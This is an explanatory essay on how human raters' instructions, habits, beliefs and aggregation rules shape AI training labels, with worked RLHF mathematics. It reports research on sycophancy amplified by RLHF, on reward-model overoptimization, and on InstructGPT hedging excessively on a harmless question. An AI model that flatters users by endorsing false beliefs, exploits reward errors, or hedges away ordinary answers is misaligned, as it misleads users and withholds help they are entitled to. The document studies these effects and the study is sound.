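Watching the teacher grade more essays won't show which of the three explanations is right, because they all predict the same choices. Any reward function will fit her choices if we pair it with a planner that ignores it and just produces the observed behaviour. An observer who guesses the teacher's values from her choices alone, and acts for her on that guess, can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

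When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the table are only slightly longer than that description. A realistic account of what the teacher values and how tiredness or a pupil's reputation misleads her would contain more information, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be longer.

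Simplicity also can't tell us whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner, −p, that treats every value as if it had the opposite sign, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we reverse both the planner and the values, the two changes cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The program for the reversed explanation is only a few instructions longer than the original. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the right explanation would be the shortest. Their argument applies to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled exactly what makes a language reasonable.

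One objection is that people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They note that people often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally, and infer that people share assumptions they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. Some of these assumptions may be modest, such as that people usually manage to do easy things they want to do. That assumption lets us dismiss the idea that the teacher hates long essays and chooses them by mistake every time.

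Modest assumptions like this may be enough for many practical purposes, but they help less when two ordinary explanations compete. The teacher may value thorough work and correctly find it in the longer essays, or she may value good arguments and mistake length for quality. Many existing methods assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make only random mistakes. Such a method would treat the teacher's preference for length as part of what she values, even if it were a mistake. We could point out the length of the essays and ask her to grade them again. If she changed her mind, we would still have to assume that her second opinion reflected her values better than her first.

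### Rules and critics

Nobody can remove every value judgement from an evaluation, so calling one objective must mean something more modest. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe an ideal they call mechanical objectivity, which spread among scientists in the nineteenth century. Its followers tried to record nature by procedures, such as photography, that left no room for personal judgement. The physicist Arthur Worthington, for example, had spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical shapes. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he saw that real splashes were irregular, and realised he had been treating the irregularities as accidents and leaving them out.

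Another historian, Theodore Porter, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often respond to outsiders' distrust by adopting strict numerical rules. People may let an expert they trust use her discretion, but an official they distrust needs a calculation that anyone can check. The consumer-price index, an example in *Scientific Objectivity*, is such a calculation, though it still rests on a disputed ethical assumption.

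A fixed rule can protect a pupil from an examiner's dislike or bad mood. It also applies any mistake its designers made to every pupil.

The philosopher Helen Longino offers a way to find such mistakes. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that values can influence science through background assumptions, which people who share them seldom notice. She therefore treats objectivity as a quality of communities rather than individual scientists. A community is more objective if it has recognised places for criticism and standards that critics can appeal to, is willing to change its views in response, and gives everyone qualified to take part a roughly equal hearing.

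The fifteen teachers in Kahn's study shared standards, but they had no one to ask why an essay needed five paragraphs, as a novelist, an employer or a teacher from another country might have. Such criticism can reveal a mistake that everyone in a group makes, which adding more graders from that group can't do. It isn't guaranteed to work, because the critics may share the same assumption, and the community also has to decide who is qualified to criticise it.

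### Why a necessary judgement need not be arbitrary

Evaluations vary in how much their results depend on who scores the work, or on that person's mood and tiredness, but none can be free of all views about what is worth measuring. To judge quality, someone has to decide which properties matter and how much. Any pass or fail decision under uncertainty also assumes something about how bad a wrong pass or a wrong fail would be.

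These decisions need not be arbitrary. Suppose one member of a licensing board thinks that wrongly passing a bus driver is four times as bad as wrongly failing one, and another thinks it is nine times as bad. They can check accident records and how long a wrongly failed driver waits for another test. This may not bring them to full agreement, but it could give them good reason to reject treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Once they agree on a ratio, they can calculate the threshold, which is 0.8 for a ratio of four and 0.9 for a ratio of nine. A board that chose four and then passed candidates at 0.5 would be making a mistake.

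Rudner also thought scientists could pursue objectivity while making value judgements. In his view, they become more objective by stating precisely which value judgements they are making, and ignoring those judgements leaves part of their method out of control. A licensing board could follow this advice by publishing its ratio, so that bus companies, passengers and failed candidates could dispute it.

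## Whose views do the labels in AI training data carry?

Rudner wanted evaluators to state their value judgements precisely, but the datasets companies use to train AI rarely record the judgements behind them. Suppose a company wants a program that finds abusive comments on a news site. A designer defines "abusive" and writes instructions with a few examples. A contracting firm recruits raters, and several of them label each comment. A rule, usually majority vote, then reduces their answers to one label. If three of five raters call a comment abusive, the dataset may record only "abusive", so a program trained on it gets no information about the two raters who disagreed or the instructions they were given.

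### What the instructions decide

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, the language model that directly preceded ChatGPT, to follow written instructions. Raters judged its answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed these instructions could therefore prefer a dangerous answer in training and a refusal in the evaluation, even if her own opinion of both answers stayed the same.

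Ouyang and colleagues also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", a question they had used early in the project, because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These are easier to answer, but they cover only part of what people mean by harm.

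Instructions to raters can have unintended effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

The examples in a set of instructions can also influence what workers write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 language benchmarks for which paid workers had written questions after seeing a few examples. On average, 73 per cent of a benchmark's examples followed a single pattern of words, and so did about 61 per cent of the questions that workers then wrote. In one benchmark, about how long events last, all three examples used the words "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the workers' questions, although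 they could have asked for "the duration of" an event instead. For two of the benchmarks, the pattern was much rarer in questions from workers who had seen no examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

A model can then learn the pattern instead of the task. One model trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored 76 on similar questions and 32 on the rest. The gap was usually much smaller when models trained on the full datasets. Smaller models averaged 56 on questions with the pattern and 52 on those without, and for larger models the gap was little more than a point. These workers were writing questions, not rating answers, and examples may influence ratings less because a standard of quality is harder to copy than a phrase.

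### Raters' habits and beliefs

A few people often produce most of a dataset, so their habits can affect it as much as the instructions do. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets of sentences or questions written by paid workers. In one, OpenBookQA, one of the 84 workers wrote about a quarter of the science questions in the study. A language model could often recognise the most productive workers from their text alone.

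To see whether this mattered, Geva and colleagues trained the model on questions written by most of the workers and tested it on questions written by five others. In OpenBookQA, they tried five different groups of test workers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower each time than with a random split of the questions. The largest fall is a rough estimate, because that group had written fewer than 50 questions. In the largest dataset, which had 380 workers and 400,000 examples, the changes were small and went in both directions. A developer can therefore reduce this problem by using more workers, and can detect it by testing a model on examples from people who didn't contribute to its training data.

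Using more raters doesn't settle what to do when their beliefs affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in the African American English dialect, and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard set that measures racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

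People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. The same people rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). Correcting the labels with a severity adjustment like the one for examiners assumes that a rater is strict or lenient about everything, but these raters were lenient about the anti-Black posts and, if anything, strict about the posts in African American English.

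The raters' own race mattered less than their beliefs. On a five-point offensiveness scale, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 and white raters gave them 3.59. The two groups didn't differ detectably on the posts in African American English. A company that recruited raters only for racial balance could still get quite different labels depending on what those raters believed. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal opinions, though, and raters who have to apply a detailed definition may differ less.

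*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared the original labels of 600 items from two datasets, one on socially acceptable behaviour and one on hate speech, with new ratings collected online from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. For each group of countries, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated the averages with the original labels. The acceptability labels matched ratings from English-speaking countries (correlation 0.76) more closely than those from African and Islamic countries (0.54).

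This comparison favours groups with many volunteers. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per item and African and Islamic countries about one, so the second group's averages contain far more noise. Suppose that single ratings correlate at 0.54 with the labels and at 0.51 with each other, roughly the level of agreement among the English-speaking volunteers. The average of 28 such ratings would correlate with the labels at

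0.54 × √(28 / (1 + 27 × 0.51)) ≈ 0.74

The number of volunteers could therefore explain nearly the whole gap. The comparison by native language is more convincing. The correlation was 0.76 for native English speakers and 0.62 for everyone else, who supplied about seven ratings per item. A rough correction for noise changes these to 0.77 and 0.68, so a smaller gap remains. The labels probably match the views of native English speakers better, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

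### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to produce and compare answers for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already judged, and OpenAI preferred those who agreed with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive topics. OpenAI asked about groups because, for legal reasons, it couldn't choose contractors by demographic group.

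As in an examination board, the people in charge set the standard and chose raters partly for sharing it. Ouyang and colleagues say they trained the model on their own preferences as well as their contractors', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also had some influence, since they supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons. For much of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

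Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian and a third as white, and three-quarters were under 35. These percentages are imprecise because each respondent accounts for about five percentage points and half the contractors didn't reply. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the raters who answered a similar survey were more likely to be white and American.

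The number of people hired can also overstate how many views a dataset contains. *WebGPT* (2021), another OpenAI project, used 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half the data.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI hadn't screened, agreed about 77 per cent of the time, so there is no sign that screening made raters more alike. In another test, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72 per cent accuracy and those of the fifth with 70 per cent, so most of what they learned also applied to contractors whose ratings they hadn't been trained on. This suggests that individual quirks had little effect, but the test couldn't detect a taste that all the contractors shared or had picked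 up from the instructions.

These figures describe a small group who worked on one model several years ago, so we can't infer from them who rates answers for current systems. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, found no comparable information about the raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that OpenAI's feedback became much more diverse once ordinary users in 193 countries could provide it. That is plausible, but users who give feedback may differ from those who don't, and OpenAI still decides how to use the feedback.

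### What a majority vote removes

Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, because more would have cost too much. When several people rate the same item, the rule for combining their answers can remove a view completely.

Suppose ten raters each choose between a gentle answer and a blunt one for 1,000 questions. Seven always prefer the gentle answer, and three always prefer the blunt one. They cast 10,000 votes, of which 3,000 are for blunt answers. Taking the majority vote on each question produces 1,000 labels, all for gentle answers. A model trained on these labels would get no indication that any rater preferred blunt answers.

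If the company picks raters at random for each question, the minority will sometimes win by luck.

| Raters per question | Share of labels that match the 30% minority's view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 25 | 2% |

Extra raters normally make a label more reliable. Here they do that too, but they also remove the minority's view more thoroughly.

Suppose instead that all the raters prefer gentle answers but click the wrong button 30 per cent of the time. A typical vote would still split seven to three, and two raters picked at random would still agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Majority vote is a good remedy here because it removes mistakes. But the agreement rate is the same in both situations, so we can't use it to tell them apart. InstructGPT's 73 per cent could come from a fixed minority of 16 per cent, or from people with identical tastes who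 each slip 16 per cent of the time.

Telling random mistakes from divided tastes requires following the same raters across many questions. Any two raters will agree on about 58 per cent of the questions if the disagreements come from random mistakes, but on either all or none of them if tastes are divided. A company that keeps only the majority answers can't make this check.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) did follow raters in this way in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. In one of their datasets, four people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. One rater chose "neither" most often, while another chose "contradiction" most often. A program trained on half of the 500 items was tested on identifying who had written the answers to the other half. It was right 57 per cent of the time when given a single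 answer and explanation, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It was right 96 per cent of the time when given an average of 50 answers and explanations by the same person.

The raters therefore had stable habits that were hard to see in any one answer. But some of these habits concerned writing more than judgement: features of style, such as the length of the explanation, were enough to identify the rater 50 per cent of the time. So the study is better evidence that raters differ consistently than that they differ in their values.

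Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, compared models trained only on majority labels with one that sorts labels into groups with similar values and makes a separate prediction for each group. They scored how closely each model's predictions matched the minority labels, with 1 as a perfect match. On 990 chatbot conversations that 60 people had each rated for safety, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.68 when the model used the raters' demographic groups. On a widely used set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

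The largest gains were on a dataset about moral situations that paired each label with a written reason. On the part about rights, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.64. But the model received the value group of the written reason even during testing, and a reason such as "people have a right to safety" can reveal which label its writer chose. The results support keeping minority labels, but the evidence is weakest for preference labels, the kind RLHF uses.

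### Error or information?

Developers who treat disagreement among raters as error try to reduce it before training. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) calls a label biased if it depends on anything besides the information in the data. It recommends that developers assess raters' ability, have experts validate the instructions and check a sample of the labels. These steps make sense for a question such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice assumes every question has one right answer. Some questions have several plausible answers, and people may disagree about others for good reasons.

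Both approaches can be valid for the same dataset. If raters disagree about whether a comment is abusive because the instructions don't mention sarcasm, the designer can add a rule about it and train them to follow it. A news site is entitled to such a rule, and a rater who ignores it makes a mistake. But the label then means "breaks this site's rules", and the company shouldn't present it as what people in general find abusive. More training would increase agreement whether or not the raters' earlier labels were wrong, so higher agreement doesn't show that they were.

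If a company decides to keep raters' disagreements in its data, it needs to record more than a final label for each item. In the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) linked people's ratings of AI answers to information about the people who gave them. With this information, a developer can see who disagrees and compare ways of combining their views. But if the system must either delete a comment or leave it up, someone still has to choose which way to use.

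Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called jury learning. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment, and the designer chooses the mix of people whose predicted labels count. Suppose the system deletes a comment when most of the jury would call it abusive, and the model predicts that 80 per cent of the people a comment targets would call it abusive, but only 40 per cent of everyone else. If the targeted group makes up a tenth of the jury, 44 per cent of the jury would call the comment abusive, and it stays up. If the group makes up half, 60 per cent would, and the system deletes it, as it would for any share above a quarter.

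After choosing the raters, the designer still needs a rule for combining their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The rule matters most when there are more than two options. Suppose nine raters rank a detailed answer, a short one and a cautious one as follows.

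| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Detailed | Short | Cautious |
| 3 | Cautious | Short | Detailed |
| 2 | Short | Cautious | Detailed |

The detailed answer wins if we count only first choices. If we eliminate the short answer, which has the fewest first choices, and transfer its two votes to those raters' second choice, the cautious answer wins by five to four. But in head-to-head comparisons, the short answer beats the detailed one by five to four and the cautious one by six to three. Each answer therefore wins under a reasonable rule, with the same raters and the same opinions. A designer can use social choice theory to learn how each rule behaves, but still has to decide which behaviour is fair.

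The obvious objection to all these methods is that they only move the designer's judgement to another step. Whoever picks the jury can largely determine the verdict. In Parappan and Henao's study, a psychologist decided how many value groups to sort the written reasons into, and a different number could have merged two minorities or split one. Choosing jurors by race would also have missed much of the disagreement that Sap and colleagues found, because beliefs mattered more than race. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

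Defenders of juries can reply that ordinary majority vote already has a jury, made up of whoever the contracting firm happened to recruit. If a tenth of those recruits belonged to the group a comment targets, that group had a tenth of the votes, even if nobody decided that this was fair. A designer who specifies the jury has to state the group's share. If the company publishes that share along with the predicted votes, a critic who thinks a tenth is too low can dispute the number directly, and can recalculate the result for a different jury to find, for example, that the comment would be removed once the group's share passed a quarter.

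## Which rater errors cancel in training, and which grow?

Companies usually use RLHF to train a chat system on raters' preference labels. Some errors in the labels shrink during training, while others end up larger in the system's behaviour than they were in the labels.

### From preferences to rewards

Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a number, its reward, and predicts raters' choices from the difference between two rewards:

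P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, raters should choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. We can also work backwards from the raters' choices to the rewards:

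r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P))

This is the same kind of equation as the Rasch model for examiners, with an answer's reward in place of a pupil's ability. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing.

Suppose 80 per cent of raters would prefer answer A to answer B if they thought carefully, but each label has a one in ten chance of being a slip. The expected share of labels for A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. The slips reduce the reward gap from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still has the higher reward, because random slips can only move the expected share towards 50 per cent. The share in each dataset also varies by chance, typically by 4.4 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.44 with 10,000. With enough labels, the developer will almost certainly rank the two answers correctly.

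Collecting more labels does not cancel an error that raters share. Suppose 55 per cent of raters would prefer A on its merits, but B is longer, and a liking for long answers moves 10 per cent of all the labels from A to B. The expected share for A is now 45 per cent, so the reward model ranks B higher. With 10,000 labels instead of 100, the measured share would tend to be closer to 45 per cent, and B would still rank higher.

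Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of the harmless case. If errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average value to raters, given unlimited labels and except for some unusual distributions. Raters' liking for length breaks the same-distribution condition because it helps some answers more than others.

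A developer may have only one label for each pair of answers. The reward model also learns from similar answers to other prompts, so raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out. But if raters favor long answers slightly too often across prompts, the reward model can learn to score answers higher for being long.

### How training changes a model's answers

A chat system gives each possible answer some probability. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, the developer looks for the probabilities that maximise

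E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. The original model gives answer y the probability π₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it π(y | x). E means the average over the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. It is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, and is zero if the two models are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the training, since a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers include the KL term because a reward model may be badly wrong about answers unlike those the raters saw.

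The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, call it π\*. Taking logarithms gives r = (1/β)(ln(π\*/π₀) + ln Z). If we substitute this for r, the quantity to maximise becomes (1/β)(ln Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)). A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*, where the divergence is zero.

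Training therefore multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight, exp(βr), and then rescales. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this to work out which traits become more common. Let g be 1 for an answer that has some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let E₀ be the average over the original model's answers. The trained model's answers have the trait with probability E₀[g exp(βr)]/Z. Subtracting the original probability, E₀[g], and remembering that Z = E₀[exp(βr)], gives

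change = (E₀[g exp(βr)] − E₀[g] E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance over the original model's answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that answers with the trait have higher weights on average than answers without it. This can happen even if raters don't like the trait itself. For example, if answers that agree with the user also tend to be better written, training can increase agreement because raters like good writing.

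### From 62 per cent of raters to 75 per cent of answers

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that he thinks it does. It doesn't, but 62 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with him to one that corrects him. For simplicity, suppose also that all the agreeing answers get one reward and all the correcting answers another. The reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

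If the original model agreed 30 per cent of the time, its odds of agreeing were 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.49β). At β = 1 they rise to 0.70, so the model agrees 41 per cent of the time. At β = 4 they rise to 3.04, and it agrees 75 per cent of the time.

| Share of raters who prefer agreement | Model agrees at β = 1 | Model agrees at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 21% | 6% |
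| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 49% |
| 62% | 41% | 75% |
| 70% | 50% | 93% |

Strong training exaggerates a preference for correction as well as one for agreement, so if only 38 per cent of raters prefer agreement, the model will almost never agree. If the original model had agreed half the time, training at β = 1 would have reproduced the raters' split of 62 to 38, and any stronger training would have made the model more one-sided than its raters.

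The change also depends on how often the original model showed the trait. If that frequency is p, the change in a yes-or-no trait is proportional to p(1 − p). This kind of training therefore can't amplify agreement with false beliefs in a model that never agrees with them.

A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by drawing N answers from the original model and showing the user the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. In the example, the user sees an agreeing answer unless all N answers correct him, so with four answers the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, not the size of the gap, so the chance would be the same if just 51 per cent of raters preferred agreement, provided the developer had enough labels to detect so small a majority.

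### Measuring raters' bias towards agreement

Real agreeing answers vary in quality, so they don't all have the same reward. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise raters' bias by an average over mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it:

B = average of ln(P/(1 − P))

P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a pair. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, B equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so training increases agreement if B is positive and reduces it if B is negative.

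B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers are ordinary and win 60 per cent of their comparisons, while the other 10 per cent are so fawning that they win only 1 per cent. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent overall, but B is about −0.09, because a lopsided loss counts for much more than a narrow win. If the correcting answers all have the same reward, very weak training slightly reduces agreement, but training at β = 1 increases it from 30 to 37 per cent, because it almost eliminates the fawning answers and makes the ordinary agreeing ones more common. B therefore predicts the direction of change only for weak training.

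Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. They prove that this reversal can't happen if B is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For instance, if all the probabilities are between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, a B above 0.33 guarantees that the rewards favour agreement. The 62 per cent majority in the example would be enough, since it gives a B of 0.49. A 55 per cent majority would give a B of only 0.20, so the rewards might favour either side.

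### What the reward models favoured

Shapira and colleagues tested how often this happens in three public reward models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. In each prompt, the user either added a guess to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenged a language model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" They generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the language model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average reward.

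So these reward models favoured correction on most prompts but agreement on a large minority. The figures were similar for all three, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then tried best-of-N sampling with answers from a different model. Drawing more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the rewards had favoured it, and less common on the others. One model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. The theory doesn't predict this overall increase from the share of prompts favouring agreement alone, because the increase also depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how often the original model already agreed.

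The experiments began with finished reward models, so they test only the second half of the theory, not the step from raters' bias to biased rewards. The instructions may also have affected the answers' style. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, so if the supportive answers were more confident or encouraging, the reward models may have been responding to that. Some prompts were also poor tests of false belief. One was a question about the model's favourite colour, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer.

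Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are more biased when they rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. For example, a rater who believes that muscle turns into fat might write a prompt that assumes this, then judge the replies. If the conjecture is right, giving her prompts to other raters would reduce the bias, but nobody has tested it in these experiments.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

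If a developer can't remove the bias from the labels, she can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. To calculate it, let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example about muscle, λ is 0.49, which cancels the reward gap exactly, so the trained model agrees 30 per cent of the time whatever the value of β. In the example with fawning answers, λ would be 0.30 at β = 1.

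Many cruder penalties would also reduce agreement, but Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the original, this one produces the model closest to the ordinary trained model, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty changes the balance between answers that agree and answers that correct, but not the relative probabilities within each group. If ordinary training made one correct explanation three times as likely as another, it remains three times as likely.

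But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with a false belief 30 per cent of the time before training will still do so afterwards. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. That is fairly easy for a claim about muscle, but much harder for a politically loaded question or an answer that misleads by omission. A program that detects agreement will make mistakes, which the model may learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

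### When random errors grow

More labels wouldn't change the preference of the 62 per cent, but they do reduce the random error that a reward model has when it is trained on a limited number of labels. Because of this error, a developer who searches for the highest reward will tend to find answers whose rewards are too high by luck.

Random noise in the rewards cancels when we average over all the answers, but not when we pick the answers with the highest rewards, because we then select for lucky errors as well as real quality. Suppose each reward is the answer's true value plus independent noise, and that the true values and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. If an answer's reward is 2 points above average, we should then expect its true value to be only 1 point above average. In general, the expected share of the gain that is real equals the variance of the true values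 divided by the variance of the rewards.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search becomes more intense. They needed too many labels to pay people for them, so a large reward model took the raters' place and its scores counted as the true values. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then selected answers that the smaller ones scored highly. The true score first rose and then fell, even while the smaller model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in the true score from best-of-N sampling closely followed

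gain = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and disappears at twice that distance, after which the answers are worse than the original model's. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, which also rose and fell.

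Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because the search reaches answers unlike those the raters labelled. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even when answers have become far too long. The simple noise described above can't explain the fall, because it only makes the true score rise more slowly.

Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. But the experiment treated the labels as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people really want. A taste shared by all the raters would therefore have counted as part of the true score.

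Later work suggests that the pattern is general. Some newer methods adjust the chat system directly from preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, as judged by the language model GPT-4, and that the curve for reinforcement learning fits their results well. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

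Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how much a developer can gain from a given number of labelled comparisons. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the original model that the developer allows. When the number of comparisons is the limit, going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the largest achievable gain by only about 15 per cent. A developer with ten times as many comparisons should therefore allow only slightly more divergence.

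Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of human raters. The gain followed the predicted curve closely, though in some tests a plain logarithm fitted about as well. In one set of tests, they added random errors that reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The reward models still improved with more data in much the same way, which supports the view that independent errors do limited harm. Because the added errors were random, this result does not show how much harm a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, would do.

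### Raters who want different things

Raters may disagree because an answer is good for some people and bad for others, and the reward model's inputs don't identify the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". It could be a rater's income, her mood or the instructions she received.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are richer and get 6 points of benefit from general advice and 5 from advice about grants. The other 20 per cent get 2 points from general advice and 10 from advice about grants. The average benefit is 5.2 for general advice and 6.0 for advice about grants, but 80 per cent of the labels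 favour general advice, so the reward model learns to score it higher.

The labels don't contain enough information to do better. If advice about grants were worth only 3 points to the poorer students, the average would fall to 4.6 and general advice would be the better choice, but each student's label would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

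Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if all pairs of answers are equally likely to be compared, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means the average probability of beating another answer. Developers therefore use a voting rule even if they never thought about choosing one. With more than two answers, this rule doesn't always agree with the majority. For the nine raters in the earlier example who ranked a detailed, a short and a cautious answer, it would choose the short one.

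The Borda count can choose an answer with a lower average benefit even if most raters prefer the better one. Suppose six raters like answer A best, then B, then C, and four like B best, then C, then A.

| Answer | Benefit to each of the six | Benefit to each of the four | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 60% |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 70% |
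| C | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average benefit and beats each of the others by six votes to four. But B beats C unanimously, which gives B the highest reward. Without C, A would win. The developer can therefore change the winner by adding an answer that is nobody's first choice.

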